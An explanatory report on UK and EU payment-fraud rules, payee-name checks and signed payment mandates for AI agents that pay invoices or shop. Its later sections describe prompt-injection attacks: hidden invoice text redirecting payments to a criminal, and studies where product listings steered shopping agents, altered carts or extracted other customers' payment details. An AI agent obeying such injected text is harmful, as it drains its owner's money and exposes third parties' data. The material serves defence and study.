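However, if UK Finance's total rose by 21% even without investment scams, slow reports of fake investments cannot be the whole explanation, because victims of most other scams find out much sooner. Part of the answer may be that scam payments had started to rise again before the second half of 2025, whereas the rule's first year included the quieter months before that rise. If so, some of the fall was temporary.

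UK Finance's later totals should help to settle whether the rule has reduced fraud for good, because fewer new claims will involve payments made before it took effect. The 22% rise in APP losses in the first half of 2026 is not encouraging, although some of the claims behind it will have involved payments from before the rule or outside its scope.

### Fraud that moved elsewhere

Criminals who find one kind of payment harder to exploit may switch to another, which is called displacement. Payments abroad are an obvious choice because the refund rule doesn't cover them. Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses to APP scams involving foreign accounts changed little for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

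Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period. They were already increasing before the regulator finalized the rule and fell slightly after it took effect, so displacement is a weaker explanation for this rise. Most firms included these payments in the data behind the 21% fall, so subtracting them would count many of them twice.

Scams between two accounts at the same firm, which the rule excludes, also rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, but most involved small sums. Losses to unauthorized fraud hardly changed, at £709 million in 2023 and £703 million in 2025.

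Many interviewees believed that criminals had changed their methods, and one compared fraud to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed. This is plausible, but the data cannot show how much of the increase abroad would have happened without the rule. Better monitoring may even have stopped some foreign scams. The foreign figures also use the date of the claim, so they include some older payments.

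### Costs and benefits

Frontier Economics estimates that the rule and the published comparisons of banks added £44 million to £56 million a year to payment firms' costs. Most of this went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting. Frontier scaled up answers from 17 firms, which found it hard to separate these costs from what they would have spent anyway.

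Firms paid about as much in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of smaller total losses, so refunds are not part of that sum. Consumers therefore gained the full £73 million from the fall in scams, while firms bore the added costs. The change in annual refunds at individual firms ranged from a £14 million fall to an £18 million rise.

The table shows how the net benefit shrinks once the calculation includes less certain effects.

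| Item | Effect per year | Net benefit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fall in scams | +£73m | £73m |
| Payment firms' added costs | −£44m to −£56m | £17m to £29m |
| Assumed fall in scams not yet reported | +£18m | £35m to £47m |
| Rise in scams involving foreign accounts | −£39m | −£4m to £8m |

The £18 million figure holds only if scams that victims were slow to report fell as much as those they reported quickly. That assumption may be optimistic, since nobody yet has good data on investment scams from the rule's first year. The £39 million figure holds only if the rule caused the entire rise in foreign scams, and that assumption is probably too pessimistic.

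Frontier Economics believes the net benefit is still likely to be positive, because the growth of online payments and criminals' use of AI would probably have increased fraud without the rule. This is reasonable, but Frontier does not estimate the size of that increase, and its final range includes zero.

The total leaves out delays and extra checks on legitimate payments, which the regulator estimated before the rule began would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that cost would move the range to between −£29 million and £2 million. But the total also leaves out the distress that people avoid when a scam fails. In a survey for the regulator, only 15% of victims said the scam had not affected them in the long term.

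### Four different refund rates

Claims about how much money victims get back range from 61% to 97%. The percentages differ mainly because each source leaves out different losses.

| Rate and source | Period | Money returned | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61%, UK Finance | 2024 | Refunds and recovered money | All APP losses on personal accounts in closed cases, including payments outside the rule |
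| 65%, Frontier Economics | January to September 2025 | Refunds from payment firms | Confirmed losses through Faster Payments since the rule began, including many that did not qualify for a refund |
| 88%, Payment Systems Regulator (2026) | October 2024 to March 2026 | Refunds from payment firms | Claims that firms accepted at least in part |
| 97%, Payment Systems Regulator | Not stated | Not stated | "In-scope" claims, with no formula given |

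Suppose a bank receives two claims for £1,000 each. It accepts one and refunds £900 after deducting the £100 excess. It rejects the other because the customer had sent the money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange. The method behind the regulator's 88% figure would give this bank a refund rate of 90%, because it excludes the rejected claim. Frontier Economics' method would give 45%, provided the bank recorded both losses as APP scams.

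The regulator's online dashboard, last updated in July 2026, shows that consumers made about 438,300 claims in the rule's first 18 months and firms accepted about 301,500 of them. The 88% figure applies only to the accepted claims, on which firms refunded £316 million. It is below 100% because the total includes the excess, losses above £85,000 and some payments that firms rejected within a larger claim. The 97% figure may exclude these, or it may be a share of claims rather than of money.

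Frontier Economics found that the refund rate rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it, using a similar measure for both periods. Its figures are a better guide to the rule's effect than the 27-point gap between the Payment Systems Regulator's 88% and UK Finance's 61% for 2024. The regulator presents those two figures side by side but warns in its notes against comparing them directly.

Even that improvement depends on which data are used. UK Finance's figures for personal accounts show victims getting back 68% of their losses in 2023, 61% in 2024 and 64% in 2025, the rule's first full year. Frontier Economics suggests several reasons why the sources differ, including how each treats recovered money and payments to a customer's own account. The clearest gain was at firms outside the old code, whose average refund rate rose from 16% to 35%.

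### Refunds still depend on the bank

In 2025, every former code member refunded a larger share of confirmed losses than any other firm. Refund rates ranged from 48% to 94% at former members and from 21% to 45% at other firms.

Some of this gap reflects how firms keep records and which scams their customers fall for. A firm whose customers often send money to cryptocurrency exchanges will have more losses that the rule excludes. But firms also apply the rule differently:

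- Former code members deducted an excess from 53% of claims, and other firms from 93%.
- The share of claims from customers whom firms classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%.
- Five firms rejected 20% of claims by value as civil disputes, while others rejected 2% or less.

One consumer group described two victims whose cases had the same facts, but one got a refund within five days and the other's bank refused. At most firms, about 1% to 2% of claims led to a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but at four firms outside the old code, 4% to 13% did.

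The £85,000 maximum has mattered much less so far. Only 108 accepted claims exceeded it in the first year, and some firms voluntarily paid more than the maximum. Under the £415,000 limit the regulator originally planned, victims would have received another £4.9 million, far below the £30 million a year it had predicted. The £4.9 million figure may grow as victims report more investment scams.

### Did refunds make people careless?

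Some payment firms feared that customers would take less care if they expected a refund. Economists call this moral hazard, and it would mean the rule caused some of the fraud it covers. Frontier Economics found no sign that customers had become less careful, but its evidence rules out a large change more firmly than a small one.

Firms rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had failed to meet the standard of caution. This low rate is weaker evidence of customer caution than it looks. Firms have to prove gross negligence, and some said the test was so hard to meet that they never used it, while one firm rejected 28% of its claims by value on this ground. Nobody recorded such rejections before the rule, so there is no earlier rate for comparison. The most common reason for these rejections was that the customer had not answered the firm's questions after the scam, which reveals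 little about how careful they were when they paid.

Repeat claims are a somewhat better test of whether refunds made people careless, because careless victims should be more likely to claim again. The share of claims from repeat victims rose, but it was already rising before the rule and did not rise faster afterwards. Some increase is natural, because the number of people who have claimed before grows over time.

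The best reason to doubt a large effect is that few people knew about the rule, and people are unlikely to take risks because of a refund they have never heard of. In the regulator's January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers were aware of the rule, and about half of victims did not try to get their money back. That could change as more people receive refunds. Among those who had already received one, 53% were confident of getting another if they were scammed again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims.

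Firms thought customers' carelessness would show up first in small purchases. One described a customer who buys expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without checking the seller. The number of purchase scam payments has risen by more than 10% since the rule began, which fits both that prediction and the simpler explanation that criminals turned to small sums because firms were watching large ones.

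A refund rule can also attract people who falsely claim to have been scammed. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value after confirming that the customer was lying. Suspected false claims at 18 firms rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter. The whole increase came from the medium and large firms outside the old code, which had refunded few victims before the rule, so a false claim would rarely have been worth making.

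## Checking the payee's name before paying

Unlike a refund, a payee-name check can stop a redirected payment before the money leaves the account. The UK calls its version Confirmation of Payee. The EU has required a similar service, Verification of Payee, in euro countries since October 2025. Either could protect a paying agent from a fake invoice, but how well it works depends largely on where the agent gets the name.

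### How the UK check works

A customer setting up a new payee enters a name, a sort code and an account number, and usually says whether the account is personal or business. Some accounts also need a reference, such as a building society roll number. The sending firm passes these details to the receiving firm, which compares them with its records. The firms communicate directly. According to Pay.UK's *Confirmation of Payee*, the service has no central infrastructure, only a directory of participating organizations.

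Pay.UK's *Common Confirmation of Payee questions answered* lists four possible answers:

- a match, after which the customer can go ahead;
- a close match, when the names are similar and the customer sees the actual name on the account;
- no match, when the customer learns that the name is wrong and gets advice to contact the payee;
- unavailable, for example because the request timed out, the account does not exist or the receiving firm does not offer the service.

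Ulster Bank's *What is Confirmation of Payee (CoP) and how does it work* explains that the customer decides whether to pay and must still tell the bank to do so even after a match. After a close match, the customer can contact the payee or simply replace the name they typed with the one on the screen. Revolut's *What does a close match mean in Confirmation of Payee?* warns customers that if they continue without updating the details and the money reaches the wrong payee, Revolut may not be able to get it back, although the UK refund rule may still protect them.

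A business account matches on its registered name or a trading name registered to the account. A joint account matches on either holder's name. The service checks new payees and changes to existing payees' details, but firms may not repeat the check for later payments or standing orders. Entering new bank details from a fake invoice should therefore trigger a check, even for a regular supplier.

### Who has to offer it

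In August 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest UK banking groups to introduce the check, and they began using it in 2020. By 2022, firms that still lacked the check received less than 5% of Faster Payments by value but 15% to 20% of the money lost to redirected payments, according to the regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022). The regulator therefore ordered about 400 more firms to introduce it, in two groups with deadlines in October 2023 and October 2024. More than 320 organizations now carry out over 2 million checks a day, according to the regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

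The 2022 order does not require name checks on bulk payment files, unattended payments or payments that a firm processes when the customer is not present. The Payment Systems Regulator was responding to smaller firms that send payments in batches at set times, but an agent that pays bills overnight might fall under the same exemption. A bank can still run the check, and the regulator suggested that firms might find this worthwhile.

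### Verification of Payee in the EU

The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation requires name checks on ordinary as well as instant transfers. The payer gives the payee's name and IBAN, an international account number, and the sending firm must check that they match before the payer can authorize the transfer. If the names almost match, the firm shows the payer the name on the account. If they do not match, it must warn the payer that the money may go to someone other than the named payee, but the payer can still go ahead. The firm can also let payers identify a company by its tax number or another official identifier, which avoids problems with spelling and trading names.

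Firms in euro countries had to offer the free check by 9 October 2025. Firms elsewhere in the EU have until July 2027. By April 2026, 2,768 payment firms had joined the industry scheme for these checks, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). Australia has been introducing a similar system.

The EU rule applies however the payer places the order, so a bank could not easily skip the check just because an agent placed the order. A sending firm that runs the check properly is not liable if the money goes to the wrong account because the payer gave the wrong number. If the firm fails to run the check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payer without delay. If the receiving firm caused the failure, it must compensate the sending firm.

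The regulation also requires a payment initiation service to ensure that the payee's name or account number is correct when the service, rather than the payer, supplies it. Suppose a company licensed to provide this service runs an agent that copies a criminal's account number from a fake invoice. The owner could argue that the company supplied the number, so the bank must refund the payment and recover the money from the company. The company could reply that the number came from a document the owner gave it. The regulation does not mention agents, so the result is uncertain.

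Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit many payments in one file. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* reports that in January 2026 its customers opted out for 80% of files of ordinary transfers and 67% of files of instant ones, down from 84% and 81% in October. An agent that pays a month's invoices in one file might therefore send every payment without a check, even though paying each invoice separately would have triggered one.

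### Measured effects on errors and fraud

The best evidence on whether name checks work comes from their first two years in the UK. At the six largest banking groups, the value of payments that customers accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35% in the first full year. The Payment Systems Regulator had no control group for this comparison, but the checks probably caused at least some of the fall, because it was large and a name check is a simple way to expose a typing error.

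Fraud is harder to measure, because criminals can change their methods. The regulator compared redirected payments from the same six groups to firms with the check and to firms without it. The table shows how much fraud fell at firms with the check, relative to those without it, from the third quarter of 2020.

| Compared with | Value of fraud | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
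| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

Even the early figures may overstate how much fraud the check prevented, because the regulator saw some evidence that criminals were moving to firms without it. Suppose criminals sent 100 victims' payments to each group of firms, then moved ten from the group with the check to the group without it. The first group would then receive 18% fewer than the second (90 against 110), although the number of victims had not changed. Criminals have fewer firms to move to now that nearly all UK firms offer the check.

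The effect had disappeared by mid-2022. Some firms told the regulator that criminals had begun to manipulate customers into paying despite the check, which may be why. The comparison may also have become less reliable as other fraud controls changed.

The regulator nevertheless used a 10% to 17% reduction to estimate the benefits of extending the check to 400 more firms. It expected the extension to prevent £6.5 million to £19 million of fraud and about £2 million of misdirected payments a year, at a cost to firms of around £20 million. It argued that the true benefits would be larger because universal coverage would leave criminals fewer firms without the check to exploit, and because its figures excluded victims' distress. This was a reasonable case for extending the check, but the quantified benefits alone did not clearly exceed the cost.

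Industry and official claims are often much stronger. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* relays a claim from the software company Tietoevry Banking that name checks in the Netherlands cut fraud of all kinds by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%. A name check cannot detect a stolen card or a fake investment, so an 81% fall in all fraud would need another explanation. The Payment Systems Regulator has called the UK service "a significant success story in preventing fraud", but supports this with the number of firms and checks rather than an estimate of fraud prevented.

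UK Finance's figures show that losses to redirected payments have fallen since 2020, and Frontier Economics found that impersonation and invoice scams fell after April 2023. Name checks probably contributed, but neither source separates their effect from that of payment holds, better monitoring and public warnings.

### Most mismatches are not fraud

ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association, reports in its update *Verification of Payee* that 60% of early checks in the country returned a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match. The other 7% could not be carried out. Worldline, which sells name-matching software, gives similar results in *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone*. On the first day of the EU rule, 61% of checks returned a match, 25% a close match and 14% no match.

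Very few of these mismatches can have been fraud. Frontier Economics counted about 90 scam payments per million Faster Payments in the first year of the refund rule. If the rate were similar in the EU, a million transfers would include about 90 scams and produce 140,000 "no match" results. Even if every scam caused a mismatch, there would be more than 1,500 mismatches for each scam. Some of the others would reveal genuine mistakes, but many would be false alarms.

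The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* describes several causes of name mismatches. Companies use several names, and some systems cut long names short. A firm that collects payments for others may hold the account in its own name instead of the name of the business the payer wants to pay. The European Payments Council has consulted on raising the maximum length of names in its payment schemes from 70 to 140 characters, which should help with long names.

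Technical failures add to the problem. The payment company Swan reported that nearly 19% of requests to Italian banks failed early on, although the overall failure rate later fell. UK figures on false alarms are scarce. Firms did not give Frontier Economics comparable data on how often their fraud controls stop legitimate payments.

### People who pay despite a warning

A warning that is usually wrong is easy to ignore. Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* reports a survey in which only 33% of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. Customers can also face many warnings. One interviewee gave Frontier Economics examples of payments through outside apps that took six to 16 screens.

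Criminals can also persuade a victim to distrust the bank. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that some customers refuse to believe they are being scammed, especially in romance and investment scams. Staff may need several calls, sometimes lasting hours, to change a customer's mind, and they do not always succeed.

Warnings do stop some payments. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that the Australian bank's customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments over two months after its alerts. That total probably includes legitimate payments, and some customers may have paid another way later. In a Latvian survey reported in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, 68% of people had noticed the new name check, and half of those said such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Respondents may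 have been thinking of typing errors as well as fraud. Neither source gives the share of people who go ahead after a "no match" answer, which would be the most useful figure here.

### The £960 invoice in four cases

Suppose the microbusiness's regular supplier is Hartley Print Ltd, a fictional company, and the criminal controls an account in the name of J. Mason. The table shows what a name check would probably return in four versions of the fraud. In the last version, the owner has asked the agent to buy a £960 printer from a dishonest shop, so the criminal doesn't need to redirect the payment.

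| What happens | Name the agent submits | Name on the account | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text changes only the account number | Hartley Print Ltd, from the invoice | J. Mason | No match |
| Hidden text changes the name and number | J. Mason, from the hidden text | J. Mason | Match |
| Hidden text changes both, but the agent must use a stored name | Hartley Print Ltd, from the owner's records | J. Mason | No match |
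| A dishonest shop takes payment under its own name | Bargain Printers Ltd, from its website | Bargain Printers Ltd | Match |

Checking the payee's name exposes the fraud if the criminal changes only the account number. Latvijas Banka uses this kind of fraud to explain how name checks protect people. But the agent took the supplier's name from the criminal's invoice, so the check works only because the criminal didn't change the name.

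A criminal trying to deceive a bookkeeper has a good reason to leave the payee's name unchanged, because a bookkeeper who reads that Hartley Print now wants its money paid to J. Mason may telephone Hartley Print. Hidden text aimed at an AI agent carries less risk, because no person sees it. The criminal can tell the agent to pay J. Mason, perhaps adding that Mason collects the company's debts, and the bank will confirm that the name and account number match. The match could even make the payment look safer to the agent. The UK evidence on fraud comes from attempts to deceive people, so it may overstate how much a name check would protect an agent that takes both the name and the account number from the same document.

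A stored supplier record solves this problem if the criminal cannot change it. Software outside the language model can take the name from the record and submit it with the account number from the invoice. The bank then compares J. Mason's account with the name Hartley Print Ltd and finds no match, regardless of the hidden text. But if the agent can edit the record after reading an email, the criminal can use hidden text to instruct it to change the supplier's name first, and the bank would then find a match. The owner should therefore approve changes to the record only after calling the supplier on a known number.

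A trusted name still does not guarantee a safe payment. A criminal might open a business account under a name close to Hartley Print's, or persuade a bank to register the same trading name. To avoid relying on the name alone, the owner can also store the account number and let the agent pay only approved accounts.

A stored name would not help with the dishonest shop. Bargain Printers owns the account, so the check correctly returns a match even though the shop never sends the printer. Since dishonest payees cause most UK losses to APP fraud, even a perfect name check would not prevent most of those losses. A copycat of a well-known shop might produce a mismatch if the agent submitted the real brand's name. However, an honest shop's account may also be in a company name its customers don't recognize, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of fraud.

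### What an agent should do with the answer

If the check returns "no match", software should stop the payment and ask the owner, and the agent should not be able to override the stop. Otherwise a criminal could add a sentence to the hidden text saying that the bank will report a different name because of a recent merger. People fall for such stories too, and a bank cannot ensure that its customers stop at every mismatch. But a business can set up its software to do so, however good the explanation.

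A close match is harder to handle because the bank supplies the name that would produce a full match. A person who knows the supplier may reasonably accept the correction, but an agent that always accepts it would approve any account with a similar enough name, which makes the check much less useful. The agent should instead compare the name with those the owner has already confirmed. If the owner has approved "Hartley Printing" for this account before, the payment can go ahead. If not, the agent should hold it until the owner has checked with the supplier.

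If an agent asked its owner about every doubtful answer, about 40% of checks would need the owner's attention at the rates in Luxembourg and in Worldline's data. An owner asked that often may start approving payments without reading the questions. Storing confirmed names makes this manageable for a business that pays the same suppliers each month, but it does little for a shopping agent that buys from a new seller every time.

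If the name check is unavailable, the agent has learned nothing about who owns the account. It might reasonably make a small payment to an account it has paid before, but it should hold a payment to a supplier whose bank details have just changed.

### Who receives the answer

Name checks don't cover some agent payments. Confirmation of Payee covers transfers between UK bank accounts, and the EU check covers euro transfers between payment accounts. A stablecoin payment goes to a wallet address, with no bank at the other end to confirm the owner's name. Neither service therefore covers Cloudflare's stablecoin wallets for agents or the cryptocurrency payments that Louck studied in CoralOS.

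When an agent makes a bank transfer, the result of the name check could reach the agent, its owner, both or neither, depending on how the bank and the agent's provider have connected their systems. UK and EU rules do not clearly settle which should happen. A UK bank might treat the owner as absent and skip the check. The EU regulation requires the bank to notify "the payer", but does not specify whether a message to the payer's software is enough.

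If only the agent receives the result of the name check, its language model may ignore a mismatch because the hidden text included an innocent explanation for it. If the owner receives the result only after the payment, the warning is too late, because nobody can recall a Faster Payment. It is safest for the bank or the provider to automatically block a mismatched payment and contact the owner through a channel the agent does not control.

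Whether the warning goes to the agent or its owner also affects who bears the loss. In the EU, a bank that warned only the agent could argue that it had run the check and was therefore not liable. The owner could answer that notifying software does not count as notifying the payer.

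## Signed mandates for agent payments

Besides checking the recipient's name, banks check who is sending a payment. UK and EU rules generally require strong customer authentication, in which payers prove their identity with two independent factors. These can be something the payer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). An agent can't provide a fingerprint, and its owner may be asleep when it pays. Google and Mastercard have therefore designed mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay. A mandate can prove what the user approved, but a seller can still manipulate the agent before anyone signs the mandate.

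### What strong authentication proves

Strong authentication can stop a thief who has only a stolen password. For online payments, it also ties the payer's approval to one amount and one payee, so a criminal cannot change either afterwards. It does little to protect a bookkeeper who believes a fake invoice, because the authorized person still approves the payment.

European data suggest that fraud by persuasion is growing faster than fraud by theft. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (2025) reported that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Bank transfer fraud rose 24% to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose 4% to €1.3 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. The EBA concluded that authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to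 stop, but that criminals increasingly manipulate the payer.

The transfer figures also include payments made by thieves, so they do not measure persuasion alone. Payments Industry Intelligence's *A deep dive into payment fraud in the EU* reports that manipulation of the payer caused 57% of transfer fraud by value in the first half of 2023, but one figure cannot show a trend. UK data separate theft from persuasion more clearly. In the first half of 2026, APP fraud rose there while unauthorized fraud fell slightly. Theft is still a large problem, so persuasion has added to it rather than replaced it.

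Bank transfers with strong authentication can have a higher fraud rate than those without. Regulators say this is likely because firms apply authentication more consistently to large or risky payments, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025). Strong authentication looks more effective for card payments. Plenitude's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication is often absent. Payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons too, so authentication probably explains only part of the gap.

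### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a document and whether it has changed since.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user is buying. The companies that handle the payment check the Payment Mandate, which covers the payee, the amount and the card or account used. Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's final list of items and prices. Changing the list would change the hash, so a criminal cannot attach an approved payment to a different purchase.

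When the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it. The user then sees the purchase on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app. This surface must not depend on a language model. The user confirms with a fingerprint or similar proof, and the app signs both mandates with the user's key. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates and return signed receipts.

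A user who will be absent signs "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and limits on the purchase. Once the agent finds something to buy, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check both sets of signatures and whether the purchase is within the limits.

| Record | Who signs | What it fixes |
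|---|---|---|
| Merchant's checkout | Merchant | Items, prices and total |
| Open Checkout Mandate | User, in advance | Permitted shops and products, and which agent may buy |
| Open Payment Mandate | User, in advance | Permitted payees, amounts, dates and payment methods, and which agent may pay |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | User if present, agent if not | The merchant's exact checkout |
| Closed Payment Mandate | User if present, agent if not | Payee, amount, payment method and the checkout it pays for |

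AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign on the user's behalf after obtaining the user's consent. The signature then proves only that the company vouched for that consent, so everyone else has to trust the company.

AP2's documentation assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on the limits in the mandates to cap the damage. This is a sensible starting point, but the protection depends on how well those limits are set.

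AP2 began with cards and other pull payments. Its designers plan to add bank transfers, but for now it would help shopping agents more than agents that pay invoices through Faster Payments.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a similar framework, Verifiable Intent, with Google and published it in March 2026. Legal Context Protocol, a third-party summary, describes three signed layers. The card issuer signs the first, which ties the user's identity to a card and lasts about a year. The user signs the second, which sets limits such as the amount and the type of merchant. It lasts about 15 minutes if the user confirms the purchase, and between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent buys on its own. The agent signs the third only when it buys on its own.

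One example in the introduction to *Verifiable Intent*, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, is an agent independently buying a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named tennis shop. Verifiable Intent differs from AP2 mainly in that it always starts with the card issuer's signature, whereas AP2 can rely on the agent's provider instead.

The two may eventually merge into a common standard. Google and Mastercard have contributed them to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards, which is basing its own agent payment specifications on both.

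### Manipulating the agent before anyone signs

Two research teams have shown that a seller can influence what goes into a mandate. Both use AP2's older names for its records (Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates), but the weakness they describe does not depend on the names.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system from four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes ten times under each condition. Without an attack, it ranked sensible products first. When a product's description contained hidden instructions to favor that product, the system ranked it first in all ten trials, and in six the result clearly contradicted the user's request.

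In the other attack, a dishonest user tried to persuade the system to reveal another customer's data and succeeded in two of the ten trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 6% to 51%. The study also covers only one model and one shopping request, so it shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

A larger study followed in September. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested Google's unmodified sample code for AP2, in the version where the user is present. Louck also wrote the July study of agents that sent payments to an attacker's wallet. In the new study the user is honest, and a dishonest merchant controls the text of a product listing. The team tried three attacks:

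- The listing tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. This worked in 90% of 50 trials.
- The listing tells the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price. This worked in 56% of 50 trials.
- The listing makes a false factual claim, such as that the cheaper product has been discontinued and a dearer one has replaced it. This worked in 73% of 90 trials.

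The first two results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in the sample code, and the third is for a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The factual claim worked on the older model only 23% of the time, so the upgrade made this problem worse. The researchers had also rewritten the instructions over three rounds to make them more effective. Their first attempts succeeded in only 32% and 14% of trials.

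The factual claim is the most interesting attack because it gives the agent no order to refuse. It worked on all 17 Google models in the study, at rates from 23% to 73%, and on GPT-5.5 at 41%. It worked on Claude Opus 5 only 1% of the time, and that model often resisted by checking availability with the merchant or suggesting a third product. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the exact rates will soon be out of date, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 67% rate suggests that more capable models are not necessarily more skeptical.

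Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected a false claim in all eight trials when they pasted the claim into the chat, but when it read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never recommended that product in 12 trials in which the page lacked the claim. A filter on what the user types therefore does little to protect a shopping agent, which gets most of its information from sellers.

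In all of these attacks on purchases, the signatures remain valid because the merchant did offer the cart and nobody altered it after signing. Neither team tested whether real users would approve the resulting purchases. A careful person might notice an extra item on the confirmation screen, but would probably accept a more expensive pair of shoes if the agent explained that the cheaper pair was no longer available, since shoppers routinely believe shops about their stock. The studies show that a signature does not correct a false belief held by either the agent or the user. They do not show that agents are more gullible than users.

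### Comparing the cart with the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defense that mostly does not depend on the wording of the listing. To protect payment details, it stops the agent from choosing whose account to look up. The agent instead receives a single-use token for the logged-in customer, so an instruction to fetch someone else's card has no effect.

The defense protects the cart by saving the products and prices the merchant displayed and comparing them with the cart before payment. It rejects an item that was not on display, a changed price, a total that does not add up, or a payee other than the merchant that showed the product. These checks blocked all seven kinds of corrupted cart in the study and raised no false alarms.

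The checks do nothing against a false factual claim, because the agent has chosen a displayed product at its displayed price. They accepted all 68 carts that this attack produced. The researchers therefore added a rule that asks the user to confirm any product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request. The rule caught all 68 carts, but it also interrupted legitimate purchases. In 24 cases where the more expensive product was the right choice, it asked for confirmation in all 16 where the user had set no budget and in none of the eight where the user had set one.

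Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes unnecessary questions without weakening the protection, but this seems too optimistic because their rule treats a budget as approval to spend up to it. If an £80 pair of shoes would do and the budget is £120, a dishonest seller can steer the agent to a £115 pair without triggering a question. The rule also doesn't catch a seller substituting a worse product at the same price, and it fails if the user approves without reading.

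The full set of checks takes only about 20 milliseconds per transaction and makes no extra calls to a language model. An optional scanner for suspicious text is less reliable. It wrongly flagged 12% of harmless text in a stress test, and attackers who could see its verdicts got 79% of their cart-changing instructions past it by disguising them.

### How narrow a mandate has to be

AP2's limits can block some of these attacks if someone sets them. Google's sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent does set them, but the one for purchases made while the user is present leaves them empty and relies on the user to spot a problem. Louck and colleagues tested two limits, a list of approved payees and a maximum amount, on purchases that their attacks had already corrupted. The list rejected all 634 payments to the wrong payee. A maximum equal to the displayed price rejected all 534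 inflated prices, but neither limit caught any of the 597 extra items that left the total unchanged. A tight maximum rejected all 567 purchases of a more expensive product, while a generous one allowed them.

Software can check every part of a signed mandate to "pay this supplier at this account up to £1,000", but it can check only the price in one to "buy the best running shoes under £120", unless the owner adds a list of products or shops.

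| What goes wrong | Supplier mandate | Shoe mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text directs the money to a criminal | Blocked | Allowed, if the criminal poses as a shoe shop |
| The price exceeds the limit | Blocked | Blocked |
| A false claim leads the agent to a dearer or worse product | Allowed, if the supplier sells it within the limit | Allowed, up to £120 |
| The payee takes the money and delivers nothing | Allowed | Allowed |

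The supplier mandate would stop the £960 payment to J. Mason, however persuasive the hidden text. But it also needs to include the supplier's account number, because if it named only Hartley Print, a criminal could keep the name and change the account. AP2 identifies a payee by an ID, a name and sometimes a website, with no separate field for a bank account. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, so a bank could add one for the account number. It could also link the supplier's ID to an account number in its own records.

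The mandate also needs a limit on repetition, because 20 payments of £960 would each fall under the £1,000 limit. AP2 allows a mandate to set a total budget and a maximum number of payments. Such precision makes more work for the owner, who has to sign a new mandate whenever a supplier really does change banks. A criminal could still deceive the owner into signing a mandate for the wrong account, which would be ordinary invoice fraud.

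The shoe mandate is harder to fix. No software can verify that a pair of shoes is the best, so the mandate limits the loss to £120 without making a good purchase more likely. AP2 can restrict the agent to particular product codes, so the owner could list three acceptable models, but someone who has already done the research to choose them has little need of a shopping agent. The owner could ask the agent to draw up the list, but it would have to read sellers' descriptions, and a false claim could influence the list before the owner signed it.

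A list of trusted shops is probably the best compromise. It would exclude most fake shops and still let the agent compare products, though honest new shops would lose sales.

### Mandates as evidence

Even a mandate that fails to prevent a loss can help settle who should bear it. When the agent paid a £4,000 invoice despite its £1,000 limit, the bank did not know about the limit. If the owner had signed the limit into a mandate and the bank had received it, the bank would have to explain why it let the payment through. The owner would also have much better evidence of never having consented to that payment.

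The same record can also hurt the owner. A signed mandate to pay "any invoice under £1,000" would help a bank argue that the owner authorized the £960 payment. An owner who signs a vague mandate may therefore be worse off in a dispute than one who signed nothing.

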